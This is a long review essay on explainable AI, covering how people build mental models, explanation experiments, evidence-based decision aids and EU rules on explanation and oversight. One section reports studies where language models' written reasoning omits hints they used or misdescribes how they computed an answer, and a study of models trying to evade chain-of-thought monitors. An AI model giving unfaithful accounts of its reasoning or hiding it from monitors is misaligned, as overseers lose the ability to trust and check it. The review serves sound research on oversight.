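Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller conclude that explaining is something people do, usually by asking questions and trying things out, so no text or picture is an explanation by itself. They criticise most explainable AI for addressing single outputs and giving users no way to explore when a system works well and when it doesn't.

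*Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023) argues that people start explaining an AI system to themselves as soon as they receive their first instructions on how to use it. A physician who sees only the words "heart failure" may still assume that the system noticed a large heart. The article also warns that people do not necessarily engage with explanation tools, and that some just want to get on with their work. Both claims can be true if people quickly form a theory of the system and then never check it. The support for the first claim is indirect and comes largely from experiments on learning and research on how people explain complicated things to one another.

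### How people explain things to each other

In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) collected 73 cases of explaining, with a particular interest in complex systems and technologies, and derived two models from them. *Local* explaining addresses why a device did something surprising, and *global* explaining addresses how the device works.

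A physician might ask for a local explanation if the output is "heart failure" but the heart looks normal on the X-ray, and a good answer has to address what she expected. She might ask for a global explanation before using the system, for example to find out whether it reads the X-ray or only the written report. Hoffman and colleagues note that global explanations often include particular instances and that local ones often include a generalisation.

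Klein and colleagues say that explaining includes finding out whether the learner is satisfied. This is a sensible way to decide when to stop, since a person who is still puzzled will usually show it or ask another question. But a shallow or false explanation can also satisfy people. A teacher can check a student's understanding by giving them a new problem, but few AI systems check their users' understanding in this way.

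Klein later drew the 23 cases behind the plausibility transition model from what appears to be the same collection. If so, the two models do not independently support each other.

The study changed how some researchers thought about explainable AI. Early researchers in the field, including those in a large programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, assumed that if a system gave users an explanation, they would understand the system and perform better. Hoffman and colleagues call this "spoon feeding". In their revised account, users try to make sense of the system, see how it performs and correct their ideas about it, using explanations as one source of information.

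They also argue that people need explanations mainly when something triggers it, such as a surprise or trouble reaching a goal. Their list of triggers includes "Why didn't it do z?" and "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" Many early systems displayed their reasons whether or not anybody had a question.

In a 2020 thesis by Lamia Alam, which Mueller and colleagues summarise, people used a simulated diagnostic system. Explanations affected their trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. Explaining a particular decision improved satisfaction at that moment, while explaining how the system worked affected people's final ratings of their understanding. Physicians often give their reasons for a diagnosis in words, but written reasons from the simulated system did not make its users more satisfied. These results are mostly about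 how people felt, so they are a better guide to when people want an explanation than to when it helps them find a mistake.

### Showing people where a system fails

Designers can try to give people good material for building their own account of a system. Mueller and colleagues describe a "Self-Explanation Scorecard" that sorts such material into eight levels. The examples here apply it to the heart-failure diagnosis.

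| Level | What the physician might get |
|---|---|
| Null | Only the diagnosis |
| Features | The X-ray with the important regions highlighted |
| Successes | Earlier cases in which the system was right |
| Mechanisms | A general description of how the system works |
| AI reasoning | The rules or weights behind this diagnosis |
| Failures | Earlier cases in which the system was wrong |
| Comparisons | A similar child for whom the output was "pneumonia" |
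| Diagnoses of failures | The reasons for the earlier mistakes |

The levels are ordered by the complexity of the reasoning they support. Mueller and colleagues expect higher levels to generally work better than lower ones, but do not claim that they always will. They report that the scorecard was useful for helping developers see the strengths and weaknesses of their systems, but this does not show that users of a high-scoring system make better decisions.

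There is still a good argument for showing people a system's failures, because someone who has seen only its successes doesn't know when to be suspicious. If a physician knows that the system tends to wrongly diagnose heart failure when a child was badly positioned for the X-ray, she has a reason to check how this child was positioned. A hospital could discover such a pattern from past cases without knowing what happens inside the network. Explaining why the network makes the mistake is harder, but the physician may not need to know.

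Hoffman and colleagues observe that people can stop relying on an AI system when it makes a mistake no human would make, such as taking a turtle for a rifle. They add that comparing right and wrong outputs helps only people who already have some idea of how the system normally behaves. So a physician probably needs to see several typical cases before she sees the exceptions, and needs some instruction on what to conclude from them. *Explicit Rule Learning* (Linja, 2023) presents one tutorial method for training users of such systems.

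### Experiments from before language models

Researchers ran several influential experiments on explanations between 2019 and 2021, when the typical explanation was a chart, a highlighted image or a stock sentence. The results are now mainly of historical interest as measures of the technology, but they are also evidence about the people who used it.

Even specialists can misinterpret such charts. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools on a dataset with common problems, such as missing values, and then surveyed 197 more. Few of them could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Many trusted the tools too much, and some preserved their existing frame by using the charts to explain away a suspicious pattern when they should have questioned the data.

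Malin Eiband and colleagues tested explanations with no content in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). The idea came from social psychology research, which had found that people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals and gave either no explanation, a real one or an empty one. Their trust was similar with empty and real explanations.

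The experiment had 30 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference and does not show that the two were equally effective. Miller cites the result as evidence that people think they understand explanations that contain no useful information. But Eiband and colleagues measured trust, and people can trust a system more without believing they understand it.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), by Michael Chromik and colleagues, provides better evidence on feelings of understanding. The study had 40 participants in supervised sessions and 107 online, none of them technical specialists. They saw a spreadsheet-like table that listed how much each factor had pushed a particular prediction up or down, and had to work out from such examples how the model behaved in general. After a test, they rated their understanding lower than they had before. Each row was easy to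 read, which may have made the whole model seem easier to understand than it was.

Mahsan Nourani and colleagues studied first impressions in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021). Participants checked whether kitchen rules were followed in cooking videos, using a system that recognised the activities. Some began with rules the system was good at checking, and others with rules it was bad at checking. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors, although they ended up with a more accurate idea of what it could do well. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but underestimated the system.

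This result complicates the advice to show people several typical cases before the exceptions. That order may teach them more about the system but also make them less careful with it. If so, the best order depends on whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more dangerous.

Some people hardly use explanations at all. Miller describes a study in which an AI assistant recommended moves to expert board gamers. Many of them did not really engage with the recommendations, and adding explanations did not help because they mostly ignored those too. The players who did engage changed their behaviour somewhat, but not enough for a statistically significant improvement.

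### Explanations that language models write

A language model can give its reasons in fluent prose adapted to the reader. This removes the difficulty that the data scientists in Kaur's study had with charts, but it also makes the two columns of Miller's table easier to confuse.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, welcome the change. They give the example of a system that recommends a different dose of a drug and gives scores such as age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15 as its explanation. Such scores address "How did the algorithm decide?", whereas a clinician wants to know "Why does this make sense?" Meske and colleagues propose systems, which they call Explanatory AI, that answer the clinician's question. They based their design principles on a review of earlier theory, interviews with and observation of six nursing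 staff in German home care, and interviews with six AI experts.

Meske and colleagues are right that the scores are of little use at a bedside. A nurse who reads that failing kidneys clear the drug more slowly can understand the recommendation and check the patient's kidney function. But a language model can usually generate a plausible reason for a wrong dose too. Meske and colleagues recognise that somebody has to keep the explanations faithful and medically valid. Their article illustrates the principles with screen mock-ups but does not test whether nurses using such a system would catch more errors.

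In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions and varied whether the answers came with explanations and with sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when there were sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

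Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, based on the probabilities it gave to its possible answers, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct.

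Language models have improved a great deal since these experiments and make fewer mistakes. Relying on them is therefore more often right, and a study that found people trusted a 2024 model too much may not apply to a 2026 one. But an explanation that is equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong raises reliance without improving *d'*, the measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. This remains a problem when errors are rarer, and rare errors may be harder to notice.

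### Whether stated reasoning reflects the computation

The physician could lower her estimate from 69 to 20 per cent only because she had found out what the system actually relied on. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the US standards institute NIST (2021) lists as separate principles that users should be able to understand an explanation and that the explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. Researchers call an explanation that meets the second principle faithful.

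Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) how to test faithfulness without looking inside a model. They gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). This pushed the models towards answering (A), and in tests with biases like this one, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

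In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did a related test on models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint at an answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, it had presumably used the hint, so a faithful account of its reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, which could mislead people who take length as a sign of quality.

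Researchers can sometimes check a model's explanation of its answer against its internal workings. Jack Lindsey and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one pathway estimated the total while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The answer was right, but the explanation did not match how the model had computed it. People do something similar, and the nurses who could detect an infection but not say how are probably an example.

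These rates come from particular models and tests, so nobody should apply them to the systems hospitals use now. The models could also easily use the hints without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, because the text is then part of the computation. They found that models needed considerable help to hide what they were doing on such tasks.

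The physician has more reason to trust the model's stated reasoning if the diagnosis needed a long calculation than if the model could have reached it without intermediate steps. Even when the calculation is long, the stated reasoning can include a step the model actually used but omit the referral note that started the computation.

### When explanations help

Explanations have improved people's decisions in some experiments. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior in a high-risk decision task* (2022), a study by Benedikt Leichtmann and colleagues, 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt with an app that classified photographs of mushrooms. Some also saw which parts of the picture had influenced the app, and example pictures. This group was better than the others at picking edible mushrooms and leaving poisonous ones, and their trust matched the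 app's performance more closely. A separate lesson on how the app worked made no difference.

In these cases, people could compare the explanation with something in front of them. Anyone can see when the app has matched a mushroom to examples with a different cap. The sources and contradictions in Kim's experiment also gave people something to check. The display of concept scores in Kenny and colleagues' car helped drivers because they could look at the road and see that no vehicle was ahead. The empty explanations in Eiband's experiment contained nothing that people could check.

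This pattern is a plausible reading of a few quite different studies, but none of them tested it directly. An experiment could test it by giving physicians equally long and fluent explanations, half of which included a finding they could verify in the patient. If the pattern holds, the verifiable explanations should raise *d'* and the others should mostly shift the criterion.

Researchers have also looked for a format that people generally find helpful. A common candidate is the contrastive explanation, which compares what happened with what might have happened instead. Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six kinds of explanation in written scenarios such as loan applications and medical diagnoses. Contrastive explanations were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand, and ratings depended on the person and the kind of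 decision. The participants were laypeople imagining themselves in the scenarios, so their ratings do not show which explanations would help someone find a mistake.

### People who are subject to a decision

In one scenario, a bank turns down a home renovation loan for Jane, a 67-year-old retiree. Her position differs from the physician's because she already knows a good deal about her own finances and mainly wants to know why the bank's system refused her, whether her age or retirement counted against her, and perhaps what she can do about it. She also cannot look at other people's applications to see where the system fails.

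The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people in Jane's position a right to some of this. A person subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

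The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not use either to understand and challenge the decision. If the company believed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the company's interests against hers.

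In NIST's terms, the court required an explanation that was both understandable and accurate. An appealing justification for the refusal is not enough if the system did not work that way, and neither is a complete disclosure that people cannot understand. The court did not settle how anyone could check an explanation's accuracy when the system is a large neural network.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank might tell Jane, "We would have approved the loan if your credit score had been 40 points higher." This statement is short and gives Jane something to aim for, and the bank can test it by rerunning the application with the higher score.

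But the explanation can be true and still leave out what Jane most wants to know. The bank's system might also have approved the loan if she had been 50 years old, and a bank that could choose which change to mention would have little reason to mention that one. Jane could find out by asking what the result would be if only her age were different, but she would have to suspect that her age mattered, and the bank would have to be willing to answer.

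## Decision aids that give evidence instead of recommendations

Jane can only respond to a decision the bank's system has already made. A physician makes the diagnosis herself, so an AI system could help her without proposing one. Miller argues that in many serious cases this would help her more than proposing a diagnosis would.

He wants to prevent both *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance*, which means rejecting it when it is right. He thinks a *recommendation-driven aid*, which proposes an answer with or without an explanation, encourages both. A physician who distrusts the system will ignore a correct diagnosis of heart failure, while one who trusts it may fixate on heart failure and look only for signs that fit. Adding an explanation does little to help, because the aid still follows the approach that *What Does Explainable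 AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend".

A *hypothesis-driven aid*, which Miller also calls evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering. In his example, a screen for diagnosing a skin lesion lists seven possible diagnoses and highlights three likely ones. If the dermatologist selects basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back count in favour, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against. She can look at the other diagnoses in the same way before making the choice herself.

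Miller compares the two kinds of aid to two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and points out the strengths and weaknesses of your idea. When he described them to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. But people who like the idea of Prudence may not enjoy the extra work when they have to make a decision.

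### How the idea follows from the data/frame model

Miller treats a frame as a more general kind of hypothesis. He reads Klein's group as saying that experienced people use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely frames, then look for data on each in turn. Those who are good at this look for data against a frame as well as for it. A recommendation interferes with this because it gives the person a ready-made frame, and the explanation then supplies data that fit it. A hypothesis-driven aid lets the person choose the frame and supplies data for and against it.

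He also cites Rudolph's anaesthetists, because those who cleared the breathing tube had tested their diagnoses. But they tested them by treating the patient, and an aid that only sorts existing findings into "for" and "against" would not have cleared the tube.

The data/frame model also describes how people reason, including their mistakes, so an aid that fits the model will not necessarily improve their reasoning. An aid may also leave out the right hypothesis, as the planners in Kosovo did. Miller wants aids to suggest options that people have not thought of, but an aid would have helped the planners only if it or its designers had come up with the hypothesis about the mothers.

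He limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that a person is accountable for and that come up rarely enough to leave time for exploring. He accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions that an organisation makes in large numbers. He concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence will probably take more effort. The emergency physician is accountable for a high-stakes decision, but she may not have time to explore.

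### Making people think before they see the answer

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to keep the recommendation but make it harder to accept without thinking. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. In medicine it includes checklists and pauses before a doctor confirms a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In one design, people answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. For comparison, some people got the suggestion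 and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance considerably, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Forcing also didn't improve results overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people found the ingredient roughly 72 per cent of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67 per cent with forcing. Forcing seems to have made people somewhat more willing to reject the AI's suggestions in general, including good ones. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not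 evidence that asking for an answer first works better than the other two.

When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital's physicians may therefore resist the design that helps them catch errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also found signs that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. Over-reliance fell from 77 to 57 per cent among these people, which was significant, and from 50 to 37 per cent among the other participants, which was not. But the share who found the right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion rose by similar amounts in the two groups, from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent. So the evidence that forcing widens the gap between the groups is fairly weak.

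Later results vary. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forms of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* notes that in some studies forcing has increased automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it.

When people are made to stop and think, the topic may matter more than the pause. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan before drafting, and some participants had to answer questions about the plan before reviewing the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Participants thought questions about what would happen if a step changed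 were more helpful, but those questions reduced over-reliance less. Answering both kinds of question brought no further benefit and may have been counterproductive.

Miller objects that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation. In his terms, Bluster pauses before giving an opinion, but the opinion is just as one-sided. He also warns against treating intuition as a fault to suppress. He cites a 2003 study by Coderre and colleagues in which intuition led to more accurate diagnoses of stomach and bowel complaints than working through hypotheses did.

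### Calculating evidence for and against

A hypothesis-driven aid needs some way of deciding which findings support a hypothesis and how strongly. One method is the *weight of evidence*, which compares how probable a finding x is if hypothesis h is true with how probable it is if h is false:

woe(h|x) = log[P(x|h) / P(x|not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. If a physician adds a finding's weight to the logarithm of the odds of heart failure before she saw the finding, she gets the logarithm of the odds afterwards, which is Bayes' rule in another form.

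Suppose a child is short of breath, and the only possible causes are heart failure, pneumonia and asthma, all equally likely. An X-ray shows an enlarged heart, and the child has a fever.

| | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the findings | .33 | .33 | .33 |
| Probability of an enlarged heart with this condition | .6 | .2 | .2 |
| Probability of a fever with this condition | .2 | .8 | .2 |
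| Probability after both findings | .375 | .50 | .125 |

An enlarged heart has a probability of .6 with heart failure and .2 without it. Its weight is the natural logarithm of .6/.2, or +1.10. A fever has a probability of .2 with heart failure and .5 (the average of .8 and .2) without it, so its weight is −.92. The two weights add up to +.18. The starting odds of heart failure were 1 to 2, whose logarithm is −.69, and adding +.18 gives −.51. This corresponds to odds of .6 to 1, or a probability of .375.

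On balance the findings support heart failure, but they support pneumonia more. For pneumonia, the fever adds 1.39 and the enlarged heart subtracts 0.69. A physician who saw only the evidence about heart failure would see a slightly positive total and might not go on to consider pneumonia. This is a good reason to let her examine every hypothesis, as Miller proposes.

Adding the weights is exact only if the findings are independent of each other, both among children who have the condition and among those who don't. In this example, that is true for heart failure and pneumonia but not for asthma. Among the children without asthma, those with an enlarged heart mostly have heart failure and those with a fever mostly have pneumonia, so the two findings tend not to occur together. Adding the weights would therefore give asthma a probability of .09 instead of .125.

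The person using the aid may also disagree with a weight. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) suggest multiplying each weight by a number that reflects how important the person thinks the finding is. For example, a dermatologist could set this number to zero for dense hair in a photograph of a lesion if she knew that hair was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents such an aid for skin lesions, built on top of image-recognition networks. The aid classified 140 test images about as accurately as the ordinary networks it was built on. In one version the features have no names, so the dermatologist has to work out from example images what each one represents. The tests measured the software's accuracy but not whether it helped anyone make a diagnosis.

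### Whether evidence improves decisions

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of a hypothesis-driven aid with other kinds. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and the quality of its construction. One group also saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the answer, and had to guess which price the evidence referred to. The hypothesis-driven group could look at the evidence for all three prices but did not see the AI's answer.

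| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | .290 | .295 | .267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |

The hypothesis-driven group had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups. It agreed with wrong answers much less often than the group that was shown the answers, but it also rejected more right ones. All three groups took about 18 minutes.

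The Brier score here is the squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. Someone who chooses correctly with 60 per cent confidence scores .16, and so does someone who chooses wrongly with 40 per cent confidence. So the better scores may partly reflect people being less sure of their wrong answers, rather than choosing the right price more often. Being less sure of a wrong answer is still useful, because people who know they are unsure can ask for help.

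The over-reliance figures are also hard to interpret for the groups that never saw the AI's answer, because people in them could agree with that answer but not rely on it. Someone guessing at random among three prices would agree with a wrong answer a third of the time, and some houses probably misled both people and the AI. The experiment had no unaided group to show how often people would choose the AI's wrong answer anyway.

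Kornowicz's *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* did include one. In this November 2024 study, 375 people in Germany each read 20 facts about four individuals, such as their age and education, and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. The AI would have been right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool. Participants could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates.

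| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | .200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | .173 | 41 |
| Evidence, shown immediately | 64 | .185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | .201 | 57 |
| Evidence, shown on request | 91 | .230 | 52 |

The Brier score compares each probability with what the person earned, so always answering 50 per cent would give .25. The last group, which used the version closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst average score. The experiment therefore gives no sign of the improvement expected from Miller's argument, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = .154), so it does not show that the hypothesis-driven aid worsened people's scores either.

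The two experiments differed in ways that might explain the results. The income question had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and people had little to explore. Each person made only four estimates, which makes individual scores very noisy. The AI's Brier score was .178, not much better than that of unaided people, so even perfect use of its evidence might not have helped much. On the other hand, Kornowicz described the evidence in words as well as charts, because people in a pilot study had not understood the charts well.

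Some people also ignored the evidence, as Miller had feared. Of the 91 people who had to request it, 63 per cent opened it for all four individuals. They usually opened both sides within a few seconds of each other, so they probably did not start with a hypothesis and then check it.

Kornowicz and Le's team both asked people how they had decided, but drew opposite conclusions from similar answers. In Kornowicz's experiment, 92 per cent of unaided people mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 55 per cent of those who could request evidence. He thinks the second group may have relied on the aid for some of their thinking. In a second experiment with 95 people, Le's team found that the hypothesis-driven group cited the AI's evidence more often than the other groups did. They count this as a success because people used the aid.

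The quality of the evidence determines which of them is right. For one house in Le's experiment, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone in the hypothesis-driven group chose medium, but the correct answer was high. A hypothesis-driven aid can therefore recommend an answer without naming it, since people can see which option has the most support. If the model behind the aid is wrong, its evidence will often be wrong in the same direction.

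### How much evidence people require

A recommendation can change how people judge without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller tested for this with 290 people in the UK. On each of 20 trials, participants saw 16 words, some included to mislead them, and decided whether a given theme was present. The AI's answers came from GPT-4 and were right 70 per cent of the time.

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in sensitivity, which is how well people tell true themes from false ones. But the groups that saw a recommendation had a lower criterion, meaning they accepted a theme on less evidence.

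| Aid | Criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −.34 |
| Recommendation and a way to explore alternatives | −.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −.09 (not significant) |

Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. It fits Miller's argument that the recommendation itself affects people's judgment, since letting people explore alternatives alongside it made little difference. People given a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, also lowered their criterion further between the ten practice trials and the ten test trials.

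A lower criterion isn't necessarily worse. The baseline in the study's statistical model was +1.16, so people without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme. A shift of −.34 would leave them at +.82, which is still cautious. If themes were present half the time and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best criterion would be 0, and the recommendations would have moved people in the right direction. In a criminal investigation, where a false match could put an innocent person under suspicion, the higher criterion might be better.

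It is also too early to say that evidence alone leaves people's standards unchanged. The estimated shift of −.09 has a standard error of about .06, so evidence could easily have caused the same kind of shift as recommendations did, only smaller.

Benk and Miller report that experts were as susceptible as novices, but the participants were members of the public, and the "experts" were those who knew more about this kind of task. Finding themes in a list of words is also very different from diagnosing a child, because a physician can examine the patient again or order another test. Miller proposed evaluative AI and co-authored the house-price study, so he has a stake in both favourable results. Kornowicz's experiment, the only one of the three that did not involve Miller, found no benefit.

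People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. An extra 20 seconds for each of 100 patients would add more than half an hour to a breast radiologist's day.

### When withholding an answer is costly

The AI in these experiments was right between 50 and 75 per cent of the time. Many current systems are far more accurate, and withholding a recommendation that is nearly always correct could do more harm than good.

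The house-price results allow a rough estimate. The AI was right about only 6 of the 12 houses, which favours any aid that makes people less likely to agree with it. Suppose people's rates of over-reliance and under-reliance stayed the same with a more accurate AI. The share of decisions in which they accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one would then be:

| AI accuracy | With the AI's answer | With evidence for every price |
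|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 39% |
| 76% | 31% | 31% |
| 95% | 21% | 26% |

When the AI is right more than about 76 per cent of the time, withholding its answer causes more of these mistakes than it prevents. The true break-even point is probably lower, because someone who rejects a wrong price may choose another wrong one. It is higher if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, rising to about 94 per cent if it does five times as much. How often people make each mistake would also change as they learned how good the AI was, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but don't give the break-even point for a real system.

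In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 specialist clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children, with about two minutes for each. The clinicians had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. In some cases, a display collected the vital signs and examination findings as they came in. In others, it then added recommendations, which were right 75 per cent of the time.

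The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), which was not a significant improvement. The difference between the two displays was not significant either. The information display did not present the findings as evidence for or against any option, so it was only a weak version of what Miller proposes.

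The recommendations may not have caused most of the gain. They appeared at the end of each case, when the clinicians had usually already answered. In the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, clinicians changed only 15 answers from wrong to right after seeing it. They were also not significantly more accurate when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong. But one emergency physician said a surprising recommendation was useful even if the AI was mistaken, because it made the physician stop and think.

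Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can also have drawbacks. Le and colleagues cite two studies in which radiologists were less likely to use the advice if they answered first, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which non-specialists under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, if they saw the recommendation first.

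Giving people an accurate answer may not help them. Kornowicz cites a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues in which people did not clearly improve with help from an AI that was up to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than unaided people. Withholding an answer may also help people learn. In a 2022 experiment on nutrition by Gajos and Mamykina, people who saw only the AI's explanations learned more than people without AI, while those who answered first and then saw a recommendation did not. A hospital might therefore use different aids for trainees and experienced staff.

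Some designs fall between the two extremes. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza propose showing clinicians two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive case for it. Both could come from one system or from two opposing systems. In 2025 the researchers were still collecting data from medical students and clinicians.

Another option is to decide case by case whether to show a recommendation. In a 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues, which Kornowicz describes, people always saw the AI's explanation but saw its recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right. This reduced over-reliance and seemed to make people think more independently. It could spare a physician from puzzling over evidence in cases that the AI handles well, but it depends on knowing which cases those are. If the system has high confidence in a wrong answer about an unusual child,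 the physician will get a recommendation just when she most needs to consider something else.

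## What a person needs in order to oversee an AI system

Whichever kind of decision aid a hospital chooses, somebody has to notice when it is wrong. The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- (a) understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions
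- (b) stay aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene or interrupt it, for example with a stop button, so that it halts in a safe state.

The company that supplies the system has to enable people to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The organisation that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. AlgoSoc, a research group on algorithms in society, points out that the person overseeing a decision aid will typically be its user. The emergency physician would therefore be overseeing the system that advises her.

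These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which should include the system that refused Jane's loan. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which probably includes a diagnostic system sold as a medical device.

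### Understanding, interpreting and knowing about bias

Knowing a system's limits helps most when the knowledge is specific, as Joe's was when he reached the Ohio River. A physician who knows only that a system is right 94 per cent of the time has no particular reason to doubt its diagnosis of a particular child. Knowing where the system tends to fail would tell the physician what to check.

To interpret an output correctly, a person also needs to know what the input was. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that Article 14(4) does not mention the system's input. A physician could understand what "heart failure, 87 per cent" means and still be misled if she did not know that the system had been given last month's scan.

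Awareness of automation bias is the least promising item on the list. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed how strong the bias can be. Students did a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer that usually told them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, these students responded correctly to 59 per cent of events, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges.

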